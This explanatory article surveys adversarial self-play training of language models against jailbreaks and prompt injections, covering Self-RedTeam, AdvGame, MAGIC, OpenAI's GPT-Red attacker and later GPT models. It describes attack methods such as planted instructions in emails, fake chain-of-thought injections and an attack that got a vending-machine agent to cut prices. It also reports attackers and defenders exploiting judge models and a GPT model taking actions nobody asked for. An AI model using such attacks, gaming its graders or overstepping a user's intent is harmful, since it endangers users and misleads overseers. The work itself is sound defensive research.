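At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose instead that some prompt drew an unsafe answer. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must already hold it to −1 or lower. But the defender could then earn at least zero by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium.

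Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove training will reach an equilibrium. Their runs lasted 200 updates, so the defender was trained on a tiny fraction of the prompts people could write. The proof doesn't cover the rewards for format and intent, and "safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe. A real run can be far from the ideal. After training, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's test attacks, down from 74.2%.

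*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out a further gap. Because a language model's answers vary from one try to the next, the proof covers only the average reward for each prompt. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a helpful safe answer 1 and a harmful answer −1. A defender that answers a prompt helpfully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time averages 0.2. The defender can still behave this way at equilibrium, because an attacker who can hold it to zero with other prompts has no reason to send this one.

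Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer is then safe, provided that a safe refusal is always available. But this concept assumes most of what a developer would want to establish, namely that the defender responds optimally to every prompt. Such a defender is safe whoever attacks it, so the proof never uses the definition's requirements for the attacker.

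### Self-play against training one side alone

To see what self-play adds, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and a defender on fixed prompts. The attacker trained against a fixed defender kept succeeding without needing to vary its approach. By the end, 86.3% of its attacks relied on a single tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context, compared with 29.8% for the most common tactic in self-play. These shares come from about 250 attacks from each attacker, which GPT-4o sorted into 35 tactics.

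In training, the lone defender quickly learned to give almost no harmful answers to its fixed prompts, and it refused correctly more often than the self-play defender. But it did much worse on new jailbreaks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates, and the last is a win rate against a stronger model's answers to ordinary requests. "Ordinary examples" are harmless conversations that Liu and colleagues mixed into training to preserve the model's usefulness.

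| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | HarmBench jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes answered | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender alone | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender alone, ordinary examples | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
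| Self-play, ordinary examples | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play protected the model better than training the defender alone, but without ordinary examples, both methods badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation. Adding the examples repaired the damage but reduced the protection somewhat. On Llama-3.1-8B, with ordinary examples in both runs, self-play had little advantage. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time against the self-play model and 25.9% against the defender trained alone, but the other two kinds of jailbreak succeeded slightly more often against the self-play model.

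The comparison also changes two things at once. Only the attacker turns plain requests into jailbreaks, so the defender trained alone appears to have lacked jailbreaks to practise on as well as an attacker that keeps learning. Its failure shows that a model needs to practise on jailbreaks, but not that the attacker writing them has to keep learning.

The private reasoning greatly reduced over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Self-play without it cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.4% before training. With the reasoning it answered 85.2%, and with ordinary examples as well it answered 93.6%. The model trained without reasoning had apparently learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as proof of harmful intent. It still answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which contain alarming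 words but lack the structure of a jailbreak, so that benchmark did not reveal the problem. Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to over-refusal in Qwen2.5-14B.

### Two models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, which also trains attacker and defender together, but as separate models and in a game that is not zero-sum.

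For each plain request, the attacker writes two versions. A judge, which is another language model, discards any version that changes the request's meaning. The defender answers each remaining version twice, and the judge picks the better of the two answers. The better answer is the more helpful one if the request is harmless, and the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information if it is harmful. The judge then compares the defender's best answers to the two versions to decide which version was the better attack. Training makes the winning answers and the winning attack more likely.

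AdvGame has the judge choose between two answers rather than score one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them. To stabilize training, it generates the attacks and answers with a running average of each model's recent versions.

The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, which is the reverse of the defender's goal. It therefore learns to disguise each kind of request as the other, and the defender has to learn to tell them apart. Self-RedTeam also rewards its attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the important difference between the two methods is what else counts as a win for the attacker.

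Suppose a judge gives each answer to a harmful request two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it deflects the request and one for how fully it complies. A zero-sum attacker's reward is the negative of the deflection score, while AdvGame's attacker receives the compliance score.

| Defender's answer | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
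| Safe, useful redirection | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gets as much reward when the defender produces gibberish as when it gives harmful instructions. Confusing a model is probably easier than persuading it to help with something dangerous, so the attacker would tend to learn confusing prompts. The defender would mostly practice staying coherent and get little practice resisting real jailbreaks. Under AdvGame's rule, the attacker gets no more reward for gibberish than for a safe answer.

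This objection is weaker against a reward that scores harm and refusal separately. *MAGIC* uses a zero-sum reward much like Self-RedTeam's, with a weight of 1 on harm and 0.5 on refusal. If the classifier labels gibberish as harmless but not as a refusal, the attacker gets −0.5 for it, compared with −1.5 for a proper refusal and 1.5 for a harmful answer. Gibberish is then only a partial success for the defender. Paulus and colleagues don't report an experiment that changes only this rule, so its practical importance is unclear.

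### How a penalty keeps the attacks readable

AdvGame's attacker also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the attacker as it was before training. If ρ(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x and ρ_ref(x) is the reference model's probability, the attacker maximises the average of

R(x) − β log(ρ(x)/ρ_ref(x))

where R is its reward and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible attacker then writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

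ρ_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β)

This has the same form as the weights in the temperature formula, with β as the temperature and the prompts the reference model would write as the population. A smaller β therefore brings the attacker closer to the worst case.

In practice, the penalty stops the attacker from producing meaningless strings like GCG's, even though a language model gives almost every string some probability. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a prompt that earns one more unit of reward becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the others. That can make a one-in-a-million phrasing common. But if the reference model would write some string of random symbols once in 10⁶⁰ tries, the string is still far too rare to appear after its chance is multiplied by 22,000. The attacker therefore comes close to finding the worst case among readable prompts but hardly searches unreadable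 ones.

Paulus and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that developers can catch unreadable strings with a filter for improbable text, and that staying close to natural language makes the search manageable. A similar penalty on the defender helps preserve its ordinary behaviour.

### Robustness and usefulness

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame with adaptive attacks on HarmBench's harmful requests. TAP, an attack related to PAIR, explores several lines of rewriting at once. In the column for AdvGame's own attacker, a request counts as broken if any of ten tries succeeds. Arena-Hard uses a language model to grade answers to ordinary but difficult requests.

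| Model and training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker | Harmless look-alikes answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none added | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none added | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
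| Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam against the readable attacks, PAIR and TAP, and about the same against GCG, as we would expect from the penalty. Both methods still protected considerably against GCG's strings, even though neither attacker was likely to write such strings.

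AdvGame's Llama model refused or deflected about 30% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues blame its attacker, which was less capable than Qwen's and so gave the defender too few convincing examples of such requests. The model also gave harmful answers to 42.0% of "Do Anything Now" prompts. Three other defences, including latent adversarial training, kept that figure at or below 1%, but their scores for ordinary conversation were lower as a result.

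Self-RedTeam may be a weaker baseline here than it needs to be. The Llama version that Paulus and colleagues trained answered 72.8% of the harmless look-alikes, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own. AdvGame also had a much larger judge and far more compute available. An AdvGame run could use 16 chips for up to 48 hours, while a Self-RedTeam run used four chips of the same type for two to four hours.

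Wen and colleagues also train separate models, but they keep the zero-sum reward and update the two sides in alternating blocks of 15 steps. Before the game starts, they train the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 25.3% and TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%. With Self-RedTeam, the rates were 31.9% and 40.0%. The improvement was slight against an attacker that planned conversations of several turns and had ten strategies for each request. At least one strategy succeeded on 94.9% of requests before training and 85.4% after.

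### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Both AdvGame and *MAGIC* provide the comparison missing from Self-RedTeam, a defender that trains on rewritten requests from an attacker that doesn't improve.

In AdvGame, the fixed attacker learned the required format but not how to jailbreak better. The Qwen defender trained against it gave harmful answers to 16.6% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks, the figures were 5.1% and 4.7%, and usefulness hardly changed. Other parts of the method mattered more. The rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8% when the judge scored one answer at a time instead of comparing two, and to 49.5% when averaged models no longer wrote the attacks and answers.

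*MAGIC* produced a different pattern on Qwen2.5-7B. "Warmed up" means that the attacker studied the worked examples first.

| Attacker in training | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | Harmless look-alikes answered | XSTest requests answered | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Warmed up, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
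| Learning, no warm-up | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Warmed up and learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The full method was the easiest of the four to break on this test, but its defender was more useful than the one trained against a frozen attacker, which refused many more harmless requests and gave worse ordinary answers. The full method may help because a learning attacker keeps finding harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses, so the defender gets practice answering them.

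In *MAGIC*, skipping the warm-up made the defender harder to break and more inclined to refuse (third row), whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender is easier to break if its attacker starts untrained. A learning attacker seems to help in both AdvGame and *MAGIC*, but the benefit was mostly better security in the first and mostly less over-refusal in the second.

### Whether the two roles should share a model

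Liu and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender because this needs no more memory than ordinary safety training, and because the model then has to find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to the attacks that a separate attacker tends to use. They found it important to rescale the training signal separately for each role, so that one set of parameters could learn from opposite rewards.

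Wen and colleagues object that the two roles still pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues accept part of this concern and warn that people could misuse the attacking role in a released model. They recommend access controls and additional safety classifiers.

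When attacker and defender share a model, the defender's caution can also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused 25.3% of the time, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11% of the time. But sharing a model can't be the whole cause, because both of the other teams found that Llama refused to attack even as a separate model. Paulus and colleagues therefore used a version of Llama with its refusals removed, and Wen and colleagues warmed up the attacker. Such fixes are easy with separate models, but removing a shared model's refusals would remove the defender's too.

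None of the three studies isolates the effect of using one model as both attacker and defender. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that trains on scores, as Self-RedTeam does, but has separate models and swapped goals. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded against this version 15.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against the full AdvGame. Using separate models could explain much of the gap between this version and Self-RedTeam, but so could the swapped goals, the larger judge or the longer training. A proper test would hold those last three factors fixed and compare one model trained in both roles with two models trained in one role each.

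### How co-training goes wrong

A learning defender pushes the attacker to vary its attacks but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *MAGIC*, an attacker trained without the warm-up gradually narrowed to a few dominant styles, even though the defender kept changing. With the warm-up, the attacker used a broader mix of styles, including combinations that weren't in its examples, such as a role-play translated into French.

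An attacker can also raise its score by changing what the request asks for. Against a fixed defender, Liu and colleagues' attacker ended up preserving the original intent only about 60% of the time. This can train the defender to refuse harmless requests. If the attacker makes a harmful request harmless and the defender answers it, Self-RedTeam gives the defender full credit because its classifier judges the rewritten request. MAGIC uses the original request to decide whether a refusal was appropriate and has no reward for preserving intent, so its defender would lose reward for answering. The low rate of over-refusal in the finished model suggests that this didn't happen often. AdvGame prevents the problem more directly, because an attack that changes the meaning can never beat one that doesn't.

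Both sides can learn to exploit the judge. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time, the rewards for attacker and defender looked better, but the trained defender was less safe and less useful. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they read as another sign that the judge was being exploited.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains extend beyond the classifier used in training. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with one classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with another, WildGuard, the model did slightly better on most measures than one trained and tested with WildGuard. Its resistance to PAIR and other adaptive attacks also improved when scored by judges not used in training.

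The results from Wen and colleagues are less reassuring. They had two judges score answers to plain harmful requests from HarmBench: Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training reward, and GPT-4o. The judges nearly agreed on the original Qwen2.5-7B, rating 25.0% and 25.6% of its answers harmful. After *MAGIC*'s training, Qwen3Guard rated 1.9% harmful and GPT-4o rated 13.4% harmful. Wen and colleagues attribute such gaps to GPT-4o's finer and stricter grading, but that doesn't explain why the two nearly agreed before training. Exploiting Qwen3Guard can't fully explain the gap either, because Self-RedTeam's model trained with WildGuard and showed a similar gap, 4.7% against 19.4%. Perhaps training with any such classifier teaches a model to give borderline answers that classifiers tend to pass.

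A defender may also become better at resisting the attacker it trained with than at resisting other attackers. With one try per request, *MAGIC*'s trained attacker succeeded on 58.0% of harmful requests to the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37.3% for an untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on only 9.0%, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5%. But AutoDAN-turbo, an unfamiliar automated attack that builds a library of strategies as it goes, succeeded against the same defender on 54.7% of requests.

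## What OpenAI found when it trained a strong attacker

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame were small training runs by commercial standards. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacking model it described in July 2026, with about as much computation as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a commercial model.

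### Building the attacker

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It trained against a population of defenders that included GPT-5.5 and several earlier models. OpenAI mixed in some ordinary training tasks so the attacker would keep its general abilities.

Most of the training concerned two kinds of prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the hostile text is in material an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a search result. In a direct injection, the hostile text is in a message to the model and is meant to override instructions from someone with more authority, usually the developer. To get enough indirect scenarios, OpenAI converted tasks it already used to teach its models to search the web, code, use computers and handle email and calendars.

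The attacker could change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It might control the body of an email or a banner on a web page, for example, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. Automated checks, some of which used language models, enforced these limits. Typical goals were to make the agent leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

The defender's score depended on finishing the user's task, so a defender that stopped work whenever it saw something suspicious would score badly. The attacker gained nothing by merely confusing the defender.

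Paulus and colleagues predicted that an attacker rewarded for any failure by its opponent will learn to confuse that opponent. OpenAI's direct-injection scenarios offer some support for this. In those scenarios, the attacker's and defender's rewards were often opposites, and the attacker could win by causing any breach of the developer's instructions. Some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules, or to request output so intricate that the defender made formatting mistakes. A defender learns little about security from such attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company later improved the grading in these scenarios to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit.

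### Which attacker trained the best defender

Before the full run, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers in a smaller experiment on direct injections. The first was a language model with fixed parameters, prompted to write attacks. The second was also fixed, but it could test its drafts on the defender and revise them. The third could do this too, and it kept learning through self-play. All three faced a small model from the GPT-5 series.

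The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training. This is OpenAI's most direct published evidence on whether a stronger training attacker produces a stronger defender.

The experiment doesn't show why self-play worked better. The learning attacker became more skilled, but it also changed its attacks as the defender learned to block them. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train another defender against a frozen copy of the finished attacker. The comparison also measured only resistance to direct injections, so it doesn't show whether the most robust defender was also the most useful.

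Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few strategies, much as Liu and colleagues' attacker did against a fixed defender.

Letting a single defender learn didn't fully solve this problem, so OpenAI used many. This helped particularly when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack, since no one trick would then beat them all. In an early run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight, many failed. The attacker had apparently learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

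### A curriculum nobody planned

Self-play produced a schedule of attack difficulty without OpenAI setting one. The attacker would find a strategy that worked, the defender would learn to block it, and the success rate would dip until the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks only later. These included "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes it for its own.

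Wallace and colleagues saved versions of OpenAI's attacker and defender throughout the training run and matched them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. The attacker therefore did not forget how to beat earlier defenders, unlike Cai and colleagues' image classifiers, which forgot how to resist earlier attacks as the attacks in training got stronger.

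Wallace and colleagues think this rising difficulty helps both the attacker and the defender, but they did not test whether the order mattered. The self-play defender may have done well because it saw more kinds of attack, or better ones, rather than because the simple ones came first.

GPT-5.6 did not go through the co-training curriculum that produced GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-5.6 trained on injections that GPT-Red generated after finishing its own training. The GPT-5.6 results are therefore evidence about training on strong attacks, and only indirectly about co-training.

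Progress from one release to the next was slower. OpenAI had been training its commercial models on attacks from weaker forerunners of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the technical paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. GPT-5.5 had therefore already received some of the same kind of training, which makes it an awkward baseline.

### How strong the finished attacker was

To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI rebuilt the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks on the defender, and much better when it could. So a good deal of GPT-Red's advantage over people came from this testing, and the rest from training.

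The human figure may also be low because Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, required attacks to stay hidden from the user. If OpenAI's version scored only the harmful action, GPT-Red had an easier task. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Training made the most difference on hard targets. In ten new scenarios, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system it had not trained on, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's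 order.

### Training on the weaker half

OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded over repeated trials against a defender. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, where a model works on software with access to files and other tools.

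GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on all of these held-back tests and reached 89% on the best. It had never trained on these attacks, so it must have learned something more general than how to recognise particular examples. But between 11% and almost half of the attacks still succeeded, depending on the test.

The split is a fairly demanding test, since the model had to withstand attacks stronger than any in its training set. It doesn't show that training on weaker attacks works better, because OpenAI reports no model trained on the stronger half for comparison. Even the weaker attacks came from an attacker that could beat nearly every earlier OpenAI model.

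Other results look much better. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the rebuilt contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. In direct-injection scenarios, only 0.05% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also withstood every human-written attack in the 2025 contest's dataset except one, which the grader scored as successful but a human reviewer did not.

The success rates range from 0.05% to almost half largely because OpenAI counted different things. It included the held-back attacks in the test because they had often worked on another model. The contest and direct-injection figures are averages over every attempt GPT-Red made, including drafts it later improved, so they don't measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters that protect its products, and those filters would lower the success rates of real attacks.

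The improvement over older models was very large for direct injections. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had also received substantial robustness training, but that training didn't include attacks from a strong automated attacker.

OpenAI reports in its announcement that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for over-refusal with its own tests, but it gives no figures for either. The claim about capabilities is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing its task. However, several of the methods that smaller teams tested left general knowledge intact while making models refuse many more harmless requests, so a general statement about capabilities doesn't rule out over-refusal.

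### When the attacker also sets the test

Much of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness comes from the attacker that helped train it. GPT-Red or closely related attackers generated five of the six direct-injection benchmarks on which Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also outperformed GPT-5.1 on the sixth, Tensor Trust, which comes from an online game in which people attack each other's prompts.

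Comparisons with GPT-5.5 have a further bias, because the defenders GPT-Red practised against included GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had therefore learned to beat GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red. Both effects would widen the measured gap even if GPT-5.6 were no more robust in general. A fairer test would train a new attacker against each finished model, as Reddi and colleagues did with their robots.

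OpenAI's results are less favourable on an outside benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published with Claude Opus 5. On this measure, the largest safety training run on record made almost no difference. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

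The table compares attack success rates for the three models on Gray Swan's benchmark and two of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's older test uses known attacks on agents that search the web and call other software. The GPT-Red figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | GPT-Red, indirect, average per attempt | OpenAI's older test, known attacks | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
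|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 5.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 10.3% | 43.9% |

For Sol, the tests in the first and last columns roughly agree about how often one attack works, despite their different figures. A single attempt succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's test and 3.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. With fifteen independent attempts at 3.1%, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, presumably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

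Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three models, had the best score against GPT-Red but by far the worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. All three models may have learned to handle GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well, while resistance to unfamiliar attacks depended more on general ability. That would fit Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable targets are harder to jailbreak. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat a low GPT-Red score as a measure of general robustness.

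Training against automated attackers may still be useful despite the flat result for Sol. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison measures only what the full-strength attacker added. On OpenAI's older test, known attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1, which predated this training, and 30.3% of the time against GPT-5.4.

The models also differ in ways that could hide a benefit. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. This tendency might make GPT-5.6 easier for an attacker to misdirect, and the new training may have offset that added vulnerability. To measure the effect of GPT-Red alone, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the attacks and one without.

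Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the same benchmark, a tenth of Sol's rate, so there was plenty of room to improve on Sol's result. The comparison doesn't show which training method produced Anthropic's lead.

### Prompt injection in the GPT-6 models

OpenAI kept scaling up the method for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 99.79% of its indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of indirect injections, so their success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

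This time the outside test showed a clear gain as well. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. (Sol's 27.0% and the earlier 20.0% seem to come from different editions of the benchmark, so only figures from the same test are comparable.)

Gray Swan's rate fell to about a third of its earlier level, a much smaller improvement than against GPT-Red. The different ways of counting can't easily explain this. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's per-attempt rates would imply that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from about 44% to 3%. Astra had evidently improved more against the attacker used in its training than against attacks from elsewhere. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, so even the smaller gain may not be due entirely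 to adversarial training.

GPT-6 Sol, another model of the same generation, improved less. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in October. Indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time. If the test was the same, that is only about a quarter less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 14 times as often as against Astra. Direct injections succeeded 0.01% of the time, almost the same rate as against Astra.

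### Jailbreaks

GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks than on text injections. Its jailbreak scenarios also needed a different reward, in which a grader scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. One filter rejected attacks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation, and another removed attacks that already contained the harmful material and asked only for something like a translation.

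GPT-5.6 shows little sign of a benefit here. When OpenAI tested it with attackers that could change their approach over several turns, Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the updated versions released that August were again comparable to their predecessors. OpenAI warns that the test is still changing and the results are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that learning to ignore planted instructions doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse a disguised harmful request.

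OpenAI's defenses against jailbreaks relied more on safeguards outside the model's ordinary training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. It also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

GPT-6 Astra was more resistant to attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. One of OpenAI's two tests used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI had chosen these prompts because they could beat earlier models, which favours a new one. The other test is more convincing because its attackers could adapt over several turns and were quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than Sol on that test too, and OpenAI reports that it refused fewer harmless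 requests. OpenAI attributes the gain in robustness to new training techniques, but it has not separately measured how much continued training against GPT-Red contributed.

The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next release. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for its November models, notes that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened and adjusted the conditions under which both models refuse high-risk requests.

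SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, found a related problem before the release when it asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading screening. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model rarely refused when OpenAI's external classifiers were switched off, although GPT-6 Astra had refused far more often under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

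## Whether training at one strength protects at another

The case for each kind of attacker depends on whether training against attacks of one strength protects a model against attacks of another. If training against weak attacks also protected against stronger ones, developers could skip the resource-intensive search for the worst attacks. If training against the strongest attack protected against everything weaker, they would not need to collect realistic attacks. Both assumptions hold in some experiments and fail badly in others.

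### One-step training on photographs

Training against a weak attack did poorly in an early large-scale test. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a classifier on ImageNet and replaced half of each training batch with attacked images. The attack took one step, changing every pixel at once in the direction that made the network's least likely label more likely. They tested the network against this attack and against iterative attacks, which took up to 20 small steps. The table gives accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale.

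| Test attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from the correct label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The training almost cancelled the effect of the one-step attack but left the network about as vulnerable to iterative attacks as before. Even when pixels could change by at most 2, accuracy against the stronger iterative attack rose only from 23.3% to 29.1%.

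When Kurakin and colleagues used a single size of change throughout training, the network resisted only changes of that size, so they switched to a random size for each image. A one-step attack moves every pixel by the full amount, so a network trained with a limit of 16 was never trained on smaller changes, even though the limit allows them.

Some networks were trained on a one-step attack that used the correct label, and they classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones. This helps explain the failure. The attack altered images so predictably that a network could work out the correct label from the alteration, and learning to do that for one attack doesn't help against another. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their results are more varied.

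Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this did not make their models more robust and lowered ordinary accuracy. Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images the following year. Even a multi-step attack can be too weak to train on. Cai and colleagues found that one network withstood ten-step attacks but not 50-step ones.

### Short suffixes against long ones

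A more encouraging result concerns attacks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to optimise, which makes the attack stronger but slower to produce. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can defend against suffixes with a length of order M by training only on much shorter ones, with a length of order √M.

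The proof concerns the kind of simplified transformer that Fu and Wang also studied, which reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker appends M more examples and shifts each by up to a fixed distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. After training against M_train such examples, the model's error against M_test of them is at most of the order of

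d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of features in each example. Only the last term depends on the length of the suffix. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, M_test² grows by a factor of 16. Doubling the training length makes M_train⁴ grow by 16 as well, so the bound stays the same.

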